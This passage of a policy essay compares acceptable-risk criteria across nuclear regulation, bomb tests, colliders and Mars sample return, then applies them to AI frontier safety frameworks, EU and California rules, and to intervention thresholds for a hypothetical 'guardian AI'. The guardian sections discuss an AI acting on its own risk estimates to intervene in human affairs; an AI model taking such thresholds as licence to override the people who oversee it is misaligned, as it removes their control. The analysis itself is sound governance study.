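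The panel was supposed to report by June 2026, but the government missed that date. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that an assessment by the Centre for British Progress at the end of September found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. A separate panel that oversees all the reforms has met. Its chairman, the science minister Lord Vallance, told a UK parliamentary committee that he was confident of completing them by the end of 2027.

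ONR has gone ahead without the missing definitions. It consulted on its draft assessment principles from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to its announcement, reproduced in nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In the draft, ONR keeps HSE's boundaries between the three regions and tells duty-holders to choose their own risk measures and criteria, which needn't match the regulator's. ONR also published a policy on 30 September explaining that good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law doesn't prescribe it. Fingleton had wanted the government to define tolerable risk before regulators rewrote their guidance. Because the definition is late, ONR is rewriting first and may have to redo some of the work.

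### The critics

Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers warn that the reforms affect the independence of regulators. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* explains that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) operates at arm's length from ministers so that politics and economics don't drive its safety decisions. If the government describes caution as inefficiency, it changes where regulators start when they judge what is proportionate. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, the same chambers expect that some risks that would now stop a licence application may come to seem acceptable.

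Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study technology policy at the University of Sussex, go further in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), a briefing that the website nuclear-news republished in October. They object that the Review assumes nuclear power is essential without comparing it with alternatives, and that it calls the current approach to risk "overly cautious" without giving evidence readers can check. In their view, ALARP developed because nuclear accidents can do severe and lasting damage, and events have often confirmed risks that officials first denied. They also suspect a military motive, citing an estimate that civil nuclear activity is worth more than £5 billion a year to Britain's military programme.

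Stirling and Johnstone's complaint about the missing comparison is serious, even for someone who supports new reactors. They are longstanding critics of nuclear power, and their claim that it is slower and more expensive than the alternatives is disputed. But Fingleton wants the benefits of nuclear power to influence how much risk people should tolerate, and the size of those benefits depends on what Britain would otherwise build. The figure of 4.8 million tonnes of carbon is for a reactor that replaces gas, and it would be close to zero for one that replaces wind farms with enough storage. The Review states that it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

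Fingleton's argument that tolerability is a political judgement is stronger. The law firm Stephenson Harwood agrees in *Too Close To Home* (2026), which criticises ONR's limits on how many people may live near a reactor. Those limits reflect what ONR considers an acceptable risk to the public, and the firm notes that governments make similar judgements every day in medicine, transport and housing. But a government that wants more reactors has a reason to prefer a lenient definition of tolerable risk. The UK government plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further growth, climate and national security goals. A witness defending the reforms told a UK parliamentary committee that the Chancellor had asked organisations across the industry how they intended to increase their appetite for risk within the law. An independent panel offers some protection against this pressure if it publishes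 its reasons and ministers don't simply overrule it.

### What the people at risk are owed

Both sides of the British dispute mostly discuss whether the country gains enough to justify a risk. Hansson thinks this leaves out the person who bears that risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he objects to adding up everyone's risks and benefits, because a large gain to one group can then justify endangering another that gets nothing.

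Hansson starts instead from the principle that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. If this right were absolute, social life would be impossible, since anyone who drives a car puts pedestrians at some risk. He rejects limiting the right to risks above a certain probability, because a non-arbitrary figure is hard to find and because people could then impose any smaller risk on others for no good reason.

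His own solution lets other considerations override the right. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A driver endangers pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians also drive, or at least depend on goods that arrive by road. Whoever imposes a risk therefore has to justify it to each person exposed, and showing that the total benefit exceeds the total harm isn't enough.

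Suppose a plant imposes a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 on each of 1,000 neighbours. On average it will kill one of them every 100 years. If it saves the country £50 million a year, a comparison of total benefit and total harm heavily favours the plant. Hansson would ask what the neighbours receive. If they get cheaper power, jobs and protection from similar risks elsewhere, the plant may pass his test. If all the savings go to people in another region, it may fail, even though each neighbour's risk is far below HSE's limit for the public.

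Hansson's argument also weakens Fingleton's comparison with natural radiation. *Fallacies of Risk* warns against inferring that people should accept a risk because they already accept a larger one. People in Cornwall receive about 8.3 millisieverts a year, largely because of radon in the ground, but that doesn't entitle a company to give them more. The comparison does support the narrower point that if reducing a dose to 0.02 millisieverts costs a great deal without detectably improving health, the neighbours themselves might prefer the money to go elsewhere.

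Hansson doesn't require each person's actual consent, so one objector can't veto a power station. But somebody has to judge whether the system is fair and works to each person's advantage, and people will disagree about both. His principle therefore still needs an authorised body, though it changes what that body must show.

### Where the authority comes from

Industrial criteria have authority partly because the bodies that set them have legal mandates. Parliament gave HSE its functions in the Health and Safety at Work Act and made ONR a statutory body in the Energy Act 2013. ONR's risk framework has no legal status of its own, but ONR can refuse a licence or shut down a plant that breaks the law. Critics of how ONR uses these powers can ask Parliament to change them, as Fingleton has done.

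Publishing reasons lets outsiders find mistakes. Fingleton could trace the 0.02 millisievert figure back to a risk of 1 in a million and a model of cancer because the regulators had explained how they reached it. Stirling and Johnstone can't trace Fingleton's case studies in the same way.

Consultation lets people outside the regulator object before it decides, but it doesn't give them equal influence, as the objectors at Sizewell discovered. Eight weeks is a short time for a local group to study more than 100 pages of technical principles. Officials also discussed the Review with campaign groups in May 2026, according to the minutes of DESNZ's *NGO Forum* (2026), but the government had already accepted it.

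Appeals let someone else correct the regulator. A British company can challenge an inspector's order before an employment tribunal. An inspector banned the use of corroded stairways on a North Sea platform, but the oil company Chevron had the metal tested and found it strong enough. A tribunal cancelled the order, and in 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed that a tribunal could take the later tests into account. A plant's neighbours have a weaker remedy. They can ask a court to review whether a decision was lawful, but not usually whether the risk is too high. Opponents of Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C have brought seven legal challenges between them, and the government now plans to change the rules on costs so that courts give priority to stronger cases.

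Finally, regulators can revise a figure that turns out to be wrong or out of date. HSE has updated its guidelines twice, and Fingleton wants the government to review its own definition periodically. Some changes came only after a disaster, as with Three Mile Island, Enschede and Fukushima.

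## Has anyone set an acceptable probability of a worldwide catastrophe?

A few scientists and advisers to space agencies have named an acceptable probability of a worldwide catastrophe, each for a single bomb test, experiment or mission. Companies and governments have agreed that some risks from AI are intolerable, but they haven't set a maximum acceptable probability for such a catastrophe. Regulators revised some industrial criteria after an accident exposed their weaknesses. A worldwide catastrophe might leave nobody to revise the limit, so it would have to be right the first time.

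### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might make the next layer of air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago arm of the bomb project. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could react and found the danger "incredibly unlikely". Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2023) reproduces in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

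Teller and two other physicists, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the test. A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from fast-moving electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where the physicists were unsure of a value, they chose a dangerous one. Even so, they found that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

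The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published, points out that the margin was small at the most dangerous temperature, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But that was at many tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb under consideration could produce. The physicists admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they called for more work. At Teller's request, another group repeated the calculation in 1951 and got essentially the same result. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require water with about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb more than 100,000 times as powerful as any ever tested.

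The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe. The well-known figure comes from a magazine interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

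Neither version is likely to be based on a calculation. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up three in a million "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the number, because he never corrected her. If he did, the number shows roughly how much risk one senior scientist thought he could justify taking to get the bomb during a war. But Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any risk.

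Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, took the stricter view in 1946, before the first underwater test. He warned that an argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. Taken literally, this sets the acceptable probability at zero, which no calculation can meet because the person doing it might have made a mistake. According to Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025), Emilio Segrè recalled that the flash at Trinity made him wonder whether the atmosphere had caught fire, even though he knew his colleagues had ruled that out.

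### The Brookhaven and CERN colliders

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might destroy the Earth. Physicists looked most closely at the possibility that it would make a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter containing strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet that survived long enough might absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

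Theorists had convincing reasons to think this couldn't happen. Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in nature, one for Brookhaven and the other from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. High-energy particles from space have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions that resemble those in the collider. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. The CERN group used a similar argument about stars, based on how often astronomers see them explode. Kent converted the results into upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years, and multiplied some of them by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The same multiplication gives the other entries in this table:

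| Source of the bound | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven group, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven group, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are only the highest risks consistent with the evidence, so the true risk may be zero. But both groups at first presented their bounds as sufficient reassurance. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven group gave 1 in 10,000 as its most cautious bound and wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

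Kent suggests that the group might have made this mistake because the Moon's survival seems to be overwhelming evidence of safety. It rules out a high risk to the Earth but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. On the group's most cautious assumptions, if the collider were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, and the Moon's survival would be almost impossible. If the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, only one such strangelet should have formed, and the Moon would have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

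The CERN group claimed that its main bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that time, a bound of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to 1, so it would not rule out the Earth's almost certain destruction. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group refined its bounds, removed its reassurances and declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again.

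### Kent's limit

Nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk before the collider was built, so Kent tried to work one out from expected deaths. An experiment that was certain to kill one person would have more than a negligible effect on safety. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of about 1.6 in 10 billion of killing everyone also amounts to one expected death, so a negligible risk must be well below that. The CERN group's bound amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought it clear that politicians wouldn't have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

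Kent's reasoning assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. People don't always think this way. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, most people preferred a gamble to a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths. But when the options were described in terms of lives saved, most preferred the certain one. Because these preferences changed with the wording, they are a poor reason for a regulator to gamble with everyone's lives.

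Kent's second step was to compare the collider with nuclear waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of waste sites to go on reducing the risk until it was below 1 in a million per year for the people most exposed. Kent reckoned that the accidents in question would typically kill about five people. Killing 6 billion is roughly a billion times worse, so he divided the limit by a billion:

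10<sup>-6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>-15</sup> per year.

On this view, an acceptable risk of global catastrophe would have to be far below one in a million billion per year. But the Board's figure is an individual risk criterion, which doesn't become stricter as more people are exposed. Dividing such a figure by the number of potential victims is the mistake that Stanley and colleagues found among safety engineers. A catastrophe with a yearly probability just under 1 in a million would satisfy the Board's figure as it stands. To reach 10<sup>-15</sup>, Kent must also judge that an accident has to become rarer at least in proportion to the number of people it kills, as on an F-N line with a slope of -1. That judgement is reasonable, but it isn't part of the waste policy.

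Finally, Kent counted people who would never be born. If 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, the total would be

10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> lives.

This is 10 million times the number alive at any one time, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10<sup>-22</sup> per year. Kent calls this step crude and controversial. Someone who thinks that killing everyone would be only slightly worse than killing almost everyone would reject it.

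The most obvious objection to Kent's limits is that they leave out the benefits of research. Even a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives could outweigh a risk of 10<sup>-15</sup>. Kent accepts that this might justify running a risk, but says nobody could then call the risk negligible, as the collider's defenders had. Others told him that nobody could meet such strict limits. He replied that Brookhaven could almost certainly have tightened its bounds with more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments.

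Several people at CERN and Brookhaven favoured another criterion, the "asteroid test". It accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. The NRC similarly tied its safety goals to the accident and cancer risks that Americans already faced, but it allowed nuclear plants to add only 0.1 per cent to them. Kent objects that an unavoidable risk doesn't justify imposing an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't be justified on the grounds that far more die of natural causes. People may also be able to deflect an asteroid, so even the natural risk isn't fixed.

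The bounds could also be wrong. Kent argues in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that scientists normally ignore a hypothesis with a very small chance of being true, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the result could be a global catastrophe. The possibility of such an error makes it very hard to show that an experiment meets a limit of 10<sup>-15</sup>.

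CERN faced the same fears before it started its much larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Its 2008 safety review concluded that the collisions posed no danger, because cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 such experimental programmes on Earth. Like the revised Brookhaven report, it did not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Kent had wanted scientists to agree on a limit well before any risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the result.

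### A particle from Mars

Planners of missions to bring rock back from Mars have a probability limit agreed in advance, because a sample might contain organisms that might harm life on Earth. In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group advising the European Space Agency recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres across or larger should be less than 1 in a million.

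An earlier version of the requirement applied only to particles of at least 0.2 micrometres. The group lowered the size because biologists had since learned more about very small microbes and about even smaller particles that carry genes between them. It kept the probability at 1 in a million, which is a judgment about how much risk to accept that biology couldn't determine.

The criterion limits the chance of a release over a whole mission, rather than the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Most scientists think that a Martian organism, if one exists, would be unlikely to spread on Earth. If a released particle had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, a mission that just met the criterion would carry a 1 in a billion risk of extinction, or about eight expected deaths with today's population. If a release were certain to kill everyone, the same criterion would allow about 8,000 expected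 deaths. Nobody knows the actual chance that a release would kill everyone, so the planners limit the chance that a container will leak or break, which engineers can estimate.

### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Mint (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI with nuclear power at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million per year. He also said that some AI companies publicly put the risk of human extinction from their technology at 10 to 20 per cent, and that engineers at leading companies had privately told him 60 or 70 per cent. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

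The arithmetic isn't quite right. Ten per cent is 1 million times as large as 1 in 10 million, and 70 per cent is 7 million times as large. Russell also compared a yearly limit with a total probability that has no stated period.

Russell's nuclear figure is also stricter than the main nuclear criteria. Regulators commonly use about 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage at existing reactors and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. His figure matches the ONR's lower level for accidents that kill 100 or more people, but inspectors use that level only to decide when to stop asking for improvements.

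The gap is still very large after this correction. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction over 20 years, the yearly risk would be about 0.5 per cent. That is roughly 50 times the benchmark for core damage at an existing reactor and 50,000 times the ONR's lower level. Core damage is also less severe than extinction, since it can happen without killing anyone. The 10 per cent figure is the weaker part of Russell's comparison, because the figures for AI are personal judgements, whereas nuclear engineers build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Another speaker on Russell's panel, Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, didn't expect a catastrophe in the next five years.

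Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Publishing these estimates would make the companies' views easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide what probability was low enough. Compton's own estimate is also an awkward model because he probably made it up.

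### Why AI companies use capability thresholds

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that the companies were free to base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, or several other factors.

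Most AI companies based their thresholds on capabilities. For example, a company might decide that once a model can give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, it must add certain safeguards before releasing the model. The company can test for this capability by giving the model suitable tasks, but it can't test how likely the model is to cause an epidemic, because that also depends on who wants to start one, what else they need and whether anyone stops them.

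Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, criticise capability thresholds because the same capability can pose very different levels of risk. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempted attack succeeds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then 1 in 100 if one group makes an attempt every year, but about 1 in 10,000 if one group tries every century. They add that companies find it harder to justify a particular safeguard when they haven't connected it to a specific way that harm could occur.

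The best argument for capability thresholds is that risk estimates are too poor to use. Raman and colleagues find that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range of plausible values. If a company's experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the company couldn't use a limit of 1 in 10,000 to decide whether to release its model. Publishing the limit could even create false confidence, since the company would be tempted to choose whichever estimate passes.

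*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

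These scores depend on a demanding benchmark developed by a group that included some of the same researchers, most of whom work for SaferAI, an organisation that promotes this style of risk management. The scores also measure what the companies promise in their documents, not what they do. But anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability. The results also partly support the companies' defence. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that methods for analysing and evaluating risk are still immature.

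Some companies avoid an absolute limit by asking how much risk a model adds to a baseline, which might be their previous model or a competitor's. This added risk is easier to estimate, but the baseline can rise. If each new model may be up to 20 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth could be about six times as risky as the original without any company breaking its rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk could build up this way across the industry undetected.

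### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The second draft of the code, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked companies to state the conditions under which they would stop developing a model because they couldn't keep its risk below an unacceptable level.

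The final code, published in July 2025, requires companies to decide in advance how they will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

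The code therefore requires companies to set their own risk acceptance criteria, and it contains no maximum probability of catastrophe. This is closer to the ONR's recent advice that nuclear operators should choose their own risk measures than to a fixed limit like the Dutch one. But the ONR also publishes its own numbers, which it can compare with an operator's.

California relies even more on the companies' own choices. Its law SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what would count as a violation. A company that adopts a precise limit is easier to fine than one that only promises to keep risks "acceptable", so the law could discourage the precision that would make it easier to enforce.

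A company can also use a safety case to defend its decision to train or release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For AI, the company usually argues that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. But a safety case needs a definition of "acceptable". Without one, a company could present strong evidence that its safeguards block 99 per cent of attempted misuse, and nobody could say whether the remaining 1 per cent was too much.

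### Do vague thresholds lower safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the lack of agreed limits has already shifted power to AI companies. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, and focus mainly on military uses of AI. In their account, a safety assessment means little unless society has first decided how much risk it will tolerate. Governments haven't made that decision for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have made it for them.

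Khlaaf and Myers West add that companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and given them weaker meanings. An official may then wrongly believe that a system has passed the kind of test a reactor or an aircraft must pass. Companies also claim that the United States must stay ahead of China, which gives them an argument for accepting more risk whenever a strict standard would delay them. Khlaaf and Myers West expect this to cause a race to the bottom, in which unreliable AI enters weapons and essential infrastructure.

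They contrast this with the early nuclear industry, and especially with Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and society should decide whether to tolerate them. In practice, expert committees, a trade association and Starr himself all proposed numbers for nuclear safety goals, and the NRC never gave a calculation for its 0.1 per cent. But the NRC held public workshops, published drafts and took responsibility for the final figures, and no public body has done the equivalent for AI.

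Some evidence suggests that vague thresholds lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. Vague wording makes this easier, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has relaxed its standard or adapted it. A published number would make the change obvious. But the companies might have weakened a number too, and neither study shows how much the changes affected any system's safety.

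Khlaaf and Myers West also regard existential risk from AI as speculative and think that companies use it to justify lower standards, whereas Russell uses it to demand stricter ones. All three agree that elected governments should decide how much risk is tolerable.

A regulator could set a tolerable probability of catastrophe even if estimates of the risk are poor. The NRC also thought its risk estimates too uncertain for licensing, but it published numerical goals anyway and adopted the frequency of core damage as a substitute that engineers could estimate more easily. Anyone can check the substitute by estimating how many people a damaged core would probably kill. A capability threshold could be a similar substitute for AI if a regulator first chose a tolerable probability of catastrophe and then explained why models below the threshold would probably stay within it. Raman and colleagues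 recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with wide safety margins instead of waiting for better data.

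## What thresholds would these criteria give a guardian AI?

Applied to a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, the industrial criteria give thresholds ranging from 1 in 10,000 per year to less than 2 in 10<sup>23</sup> per year. These figures are only calculations, and no regulator endorses them. HSE wrote the British bands for employers, so they also need some changes before they can serve as instructions for a guardian AI. Neither HSE nor anyone else has adopted the adapted version below for that purpose.

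### Turning the three bands into instructions

A guardian could follow one instruction for each band:

- If the yearly chance of catastrophe is above the upper limit, it must act.
- If the chance is between the two limits, it may act only where the benefit justifies the cost.
- If the chance is below the lower limit, it must not act.

The first instruction is harder to carry out than its industrial counterpart, because an employer can always shut a plant that is too dangerous and a guardian has no equivalent option. If no ordinary measure brings the risk below the upper limit, the guardian would have to keep trying harsher ones, so its builders would need to list measures that it may never use, however high the risk.

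The second instruction reverses ALARP's presumption that employers must take precautions. A guardian should leave people alone unless the benefit of intervening at least equals the burden, which means a disproportion factor of 1. Builders who cared more about liberty could choose a factor below 1.

The third instruction differs most from HSE's framework. HSE still expects employers to take reasonably practicable precautions in the broadly acceptable region, but a guardian would have to stop taking them.

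"Must not act" also needs a precise meaning. While the risk is below the limit, the instruction should forbid new safeguards and require the guardian to remove existing ones whenever the risk would stay below the limit without them. If the guardian removed its safeguards as soon as the risk fell below the limit, the risk would rise again and it would have to rebuild them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) advises against rules this strict for AI companies. It recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Managers can then weigh other considerations when an estimate looks wrong, but a guardian AI that could do the same would have no firm limit on its power.

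### The thresholds for a catastrophe that kills everyone

The individual risk limits apply without conversion, because if a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. HSE's limit for the public gives an upper threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year, and its broadly acceptable level gives a lower threshold of 1 in a million per year. The American objective for prompt deaths gives a threshold of 5 in 10 million per year.

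That American figure is 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in an ordinary accident. A guardian AI that copied the method more closely would set its threshold at 0.1 per cent of the natural risk of human extinction. Nobody can observe this risk directly, but *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high it could be. If the risk were 1 in 870,000 per year, our genus, *Homo*, would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of surviving the 2 million years that it has. The true yearly risk is therefore probably lower.

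"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" also gives a weaker bound of 1 in 87,000 on the annual chance of natural extinction, using only the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed. It concludes that the chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate the odds of surviving so long would have been about one in a million. Only survivors can make this calculation, which might bias it, but the bias was small in most of the models the paper tested.

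Taking 0.1 per cent of 1 in 870,000 gives about 1 in a billion. Since 1 in 870,000 is an upper bound, the correct threshold could be much stricter. If asteroids were the only natural danger, Kent's estimates of that risk would put the threshold between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a trillion.

Applying the British and Dutch F-N lines for societal risk to a guardian AI means extending them from industrial accidents to 8 billion deaths. Another starting point is an American aviation rule, cited by Koessler and colleagues, that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Applied to the whole world for all 8,760 hours of a year, that limit would be about 1 in 114,000 per year.

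| Criterion | Calculation | Highest yearly chance | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British individual limit for the public | None needed | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| American aviation rule | 10<sup>-9</sup> × 8,760 | about 9 in a million | about 70,000 |
| British broadly acceptable level | None needed | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| American prompt-death objective | None needed | 5 in 10 million | 4,000 |
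| 0.1 per cent of natural extinction risk | 0.001 ÷ 870,000 | about 1 in a billion | about 9 |
| British F-N line, slope of -1 | 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) | about 1.3 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Dutch F-N line, slope of -2 | 0.001 ÷ (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>2</sup> | about 1.6 in 10<sup>23</sup> | about 1 in 10 trillion |

The highest and lowest thresholds differ by about 19 orders of magnitude. Most of this difference comes from the slopes of the F-N lines, since individual risk limits do not depend on the number of deaths.

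The threshold also depends on whether the lines are extended to extinction at all. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year applies to accidents that kill 50 people or more, which includes extinction. Without extending the line, this limit would allow a yearly chance of extinction twice as high as the individual limit does. The ONR's lower figure for accidents that kill 100 or more is 1 in 10 million without extension. Extended with a slope of -1, it becomes about 1.3 in 10<sup>15</sup>, close to the limit that Kent derived from nuclear waste policy.

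The extended lines also look very strict compared with the historical record. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent per year. One per cent of today's population is 80 million people, and the British line allows a 1.25 in 10 billion chance per year of killing that many. The historical rate is 160 million times higher. Past rates may not hold, but a guardian with this threshold would have had reason to intervene throughout modern history.

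A guardian would also have to prevent catastrophes that leave survivors. The smallest death toll that Bostrom counts as devastation is 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people. If everyone were equally likely to be among the dead, the individual limits would allow such an event nearly seven times as often as extinction. The upper threshold would be about 1 in 1,500 per year and the lower one about 1 in 150,000. The British line would allow about 8 in a trillion per year. These figures count only deaths, not what the survivors would lose if civilization collapsed.

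### How the risk adds up over time

A constant yearly chance p gives a total chance of 1 - (1 - p)<sup>t</sup> over t years:

| Yearly chance | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

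If the risk of extinction stayed at the upper threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would probably not last another 10,000 years. A guardian that tolerated this level would accept more risk than nature has posed to our species, since even the weakest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bounds on the risk of natural extinction is 1 in 14,000 a year. The lower threshold of 1 in a million is close to their tightest bound.

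Builders could also derive a yearly threshold from the total risk they would accept. General Atomics did something similar when it based its reactor goals on the expected length of the whole nuclear programme. If the builders would accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the period they care about, the yearly threshold is about 1 in 10,000 for a century, 1 in 20,000 for the 200 years of Goertzel's nanny, and 1 in a million for 10,000 years. They would still have to choose the total and the period, but both are easier to picture than a tiny yearly probability.

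### How far above the thresholds current estimates are

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, has given an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, without a stated period.

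A 10 per cent risk in a decade, spread evenly, is roughly 1 per cent per year. That is about 100 times the upper threshold, 10,000 times the lower one, and 8 billion times the threshold from the British F-N line. If Hubinger is right, a guardian would have to act under every criterion in the table.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and Axios notes that inside an AI company such a number can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But it would have to be 100 times too high for the actual risk to be at the upper threshold, and 10,000 times too high for it to be at the lower one, so someone whose estimate differed from his by a factor of ten would still give the guardian the same instruction.

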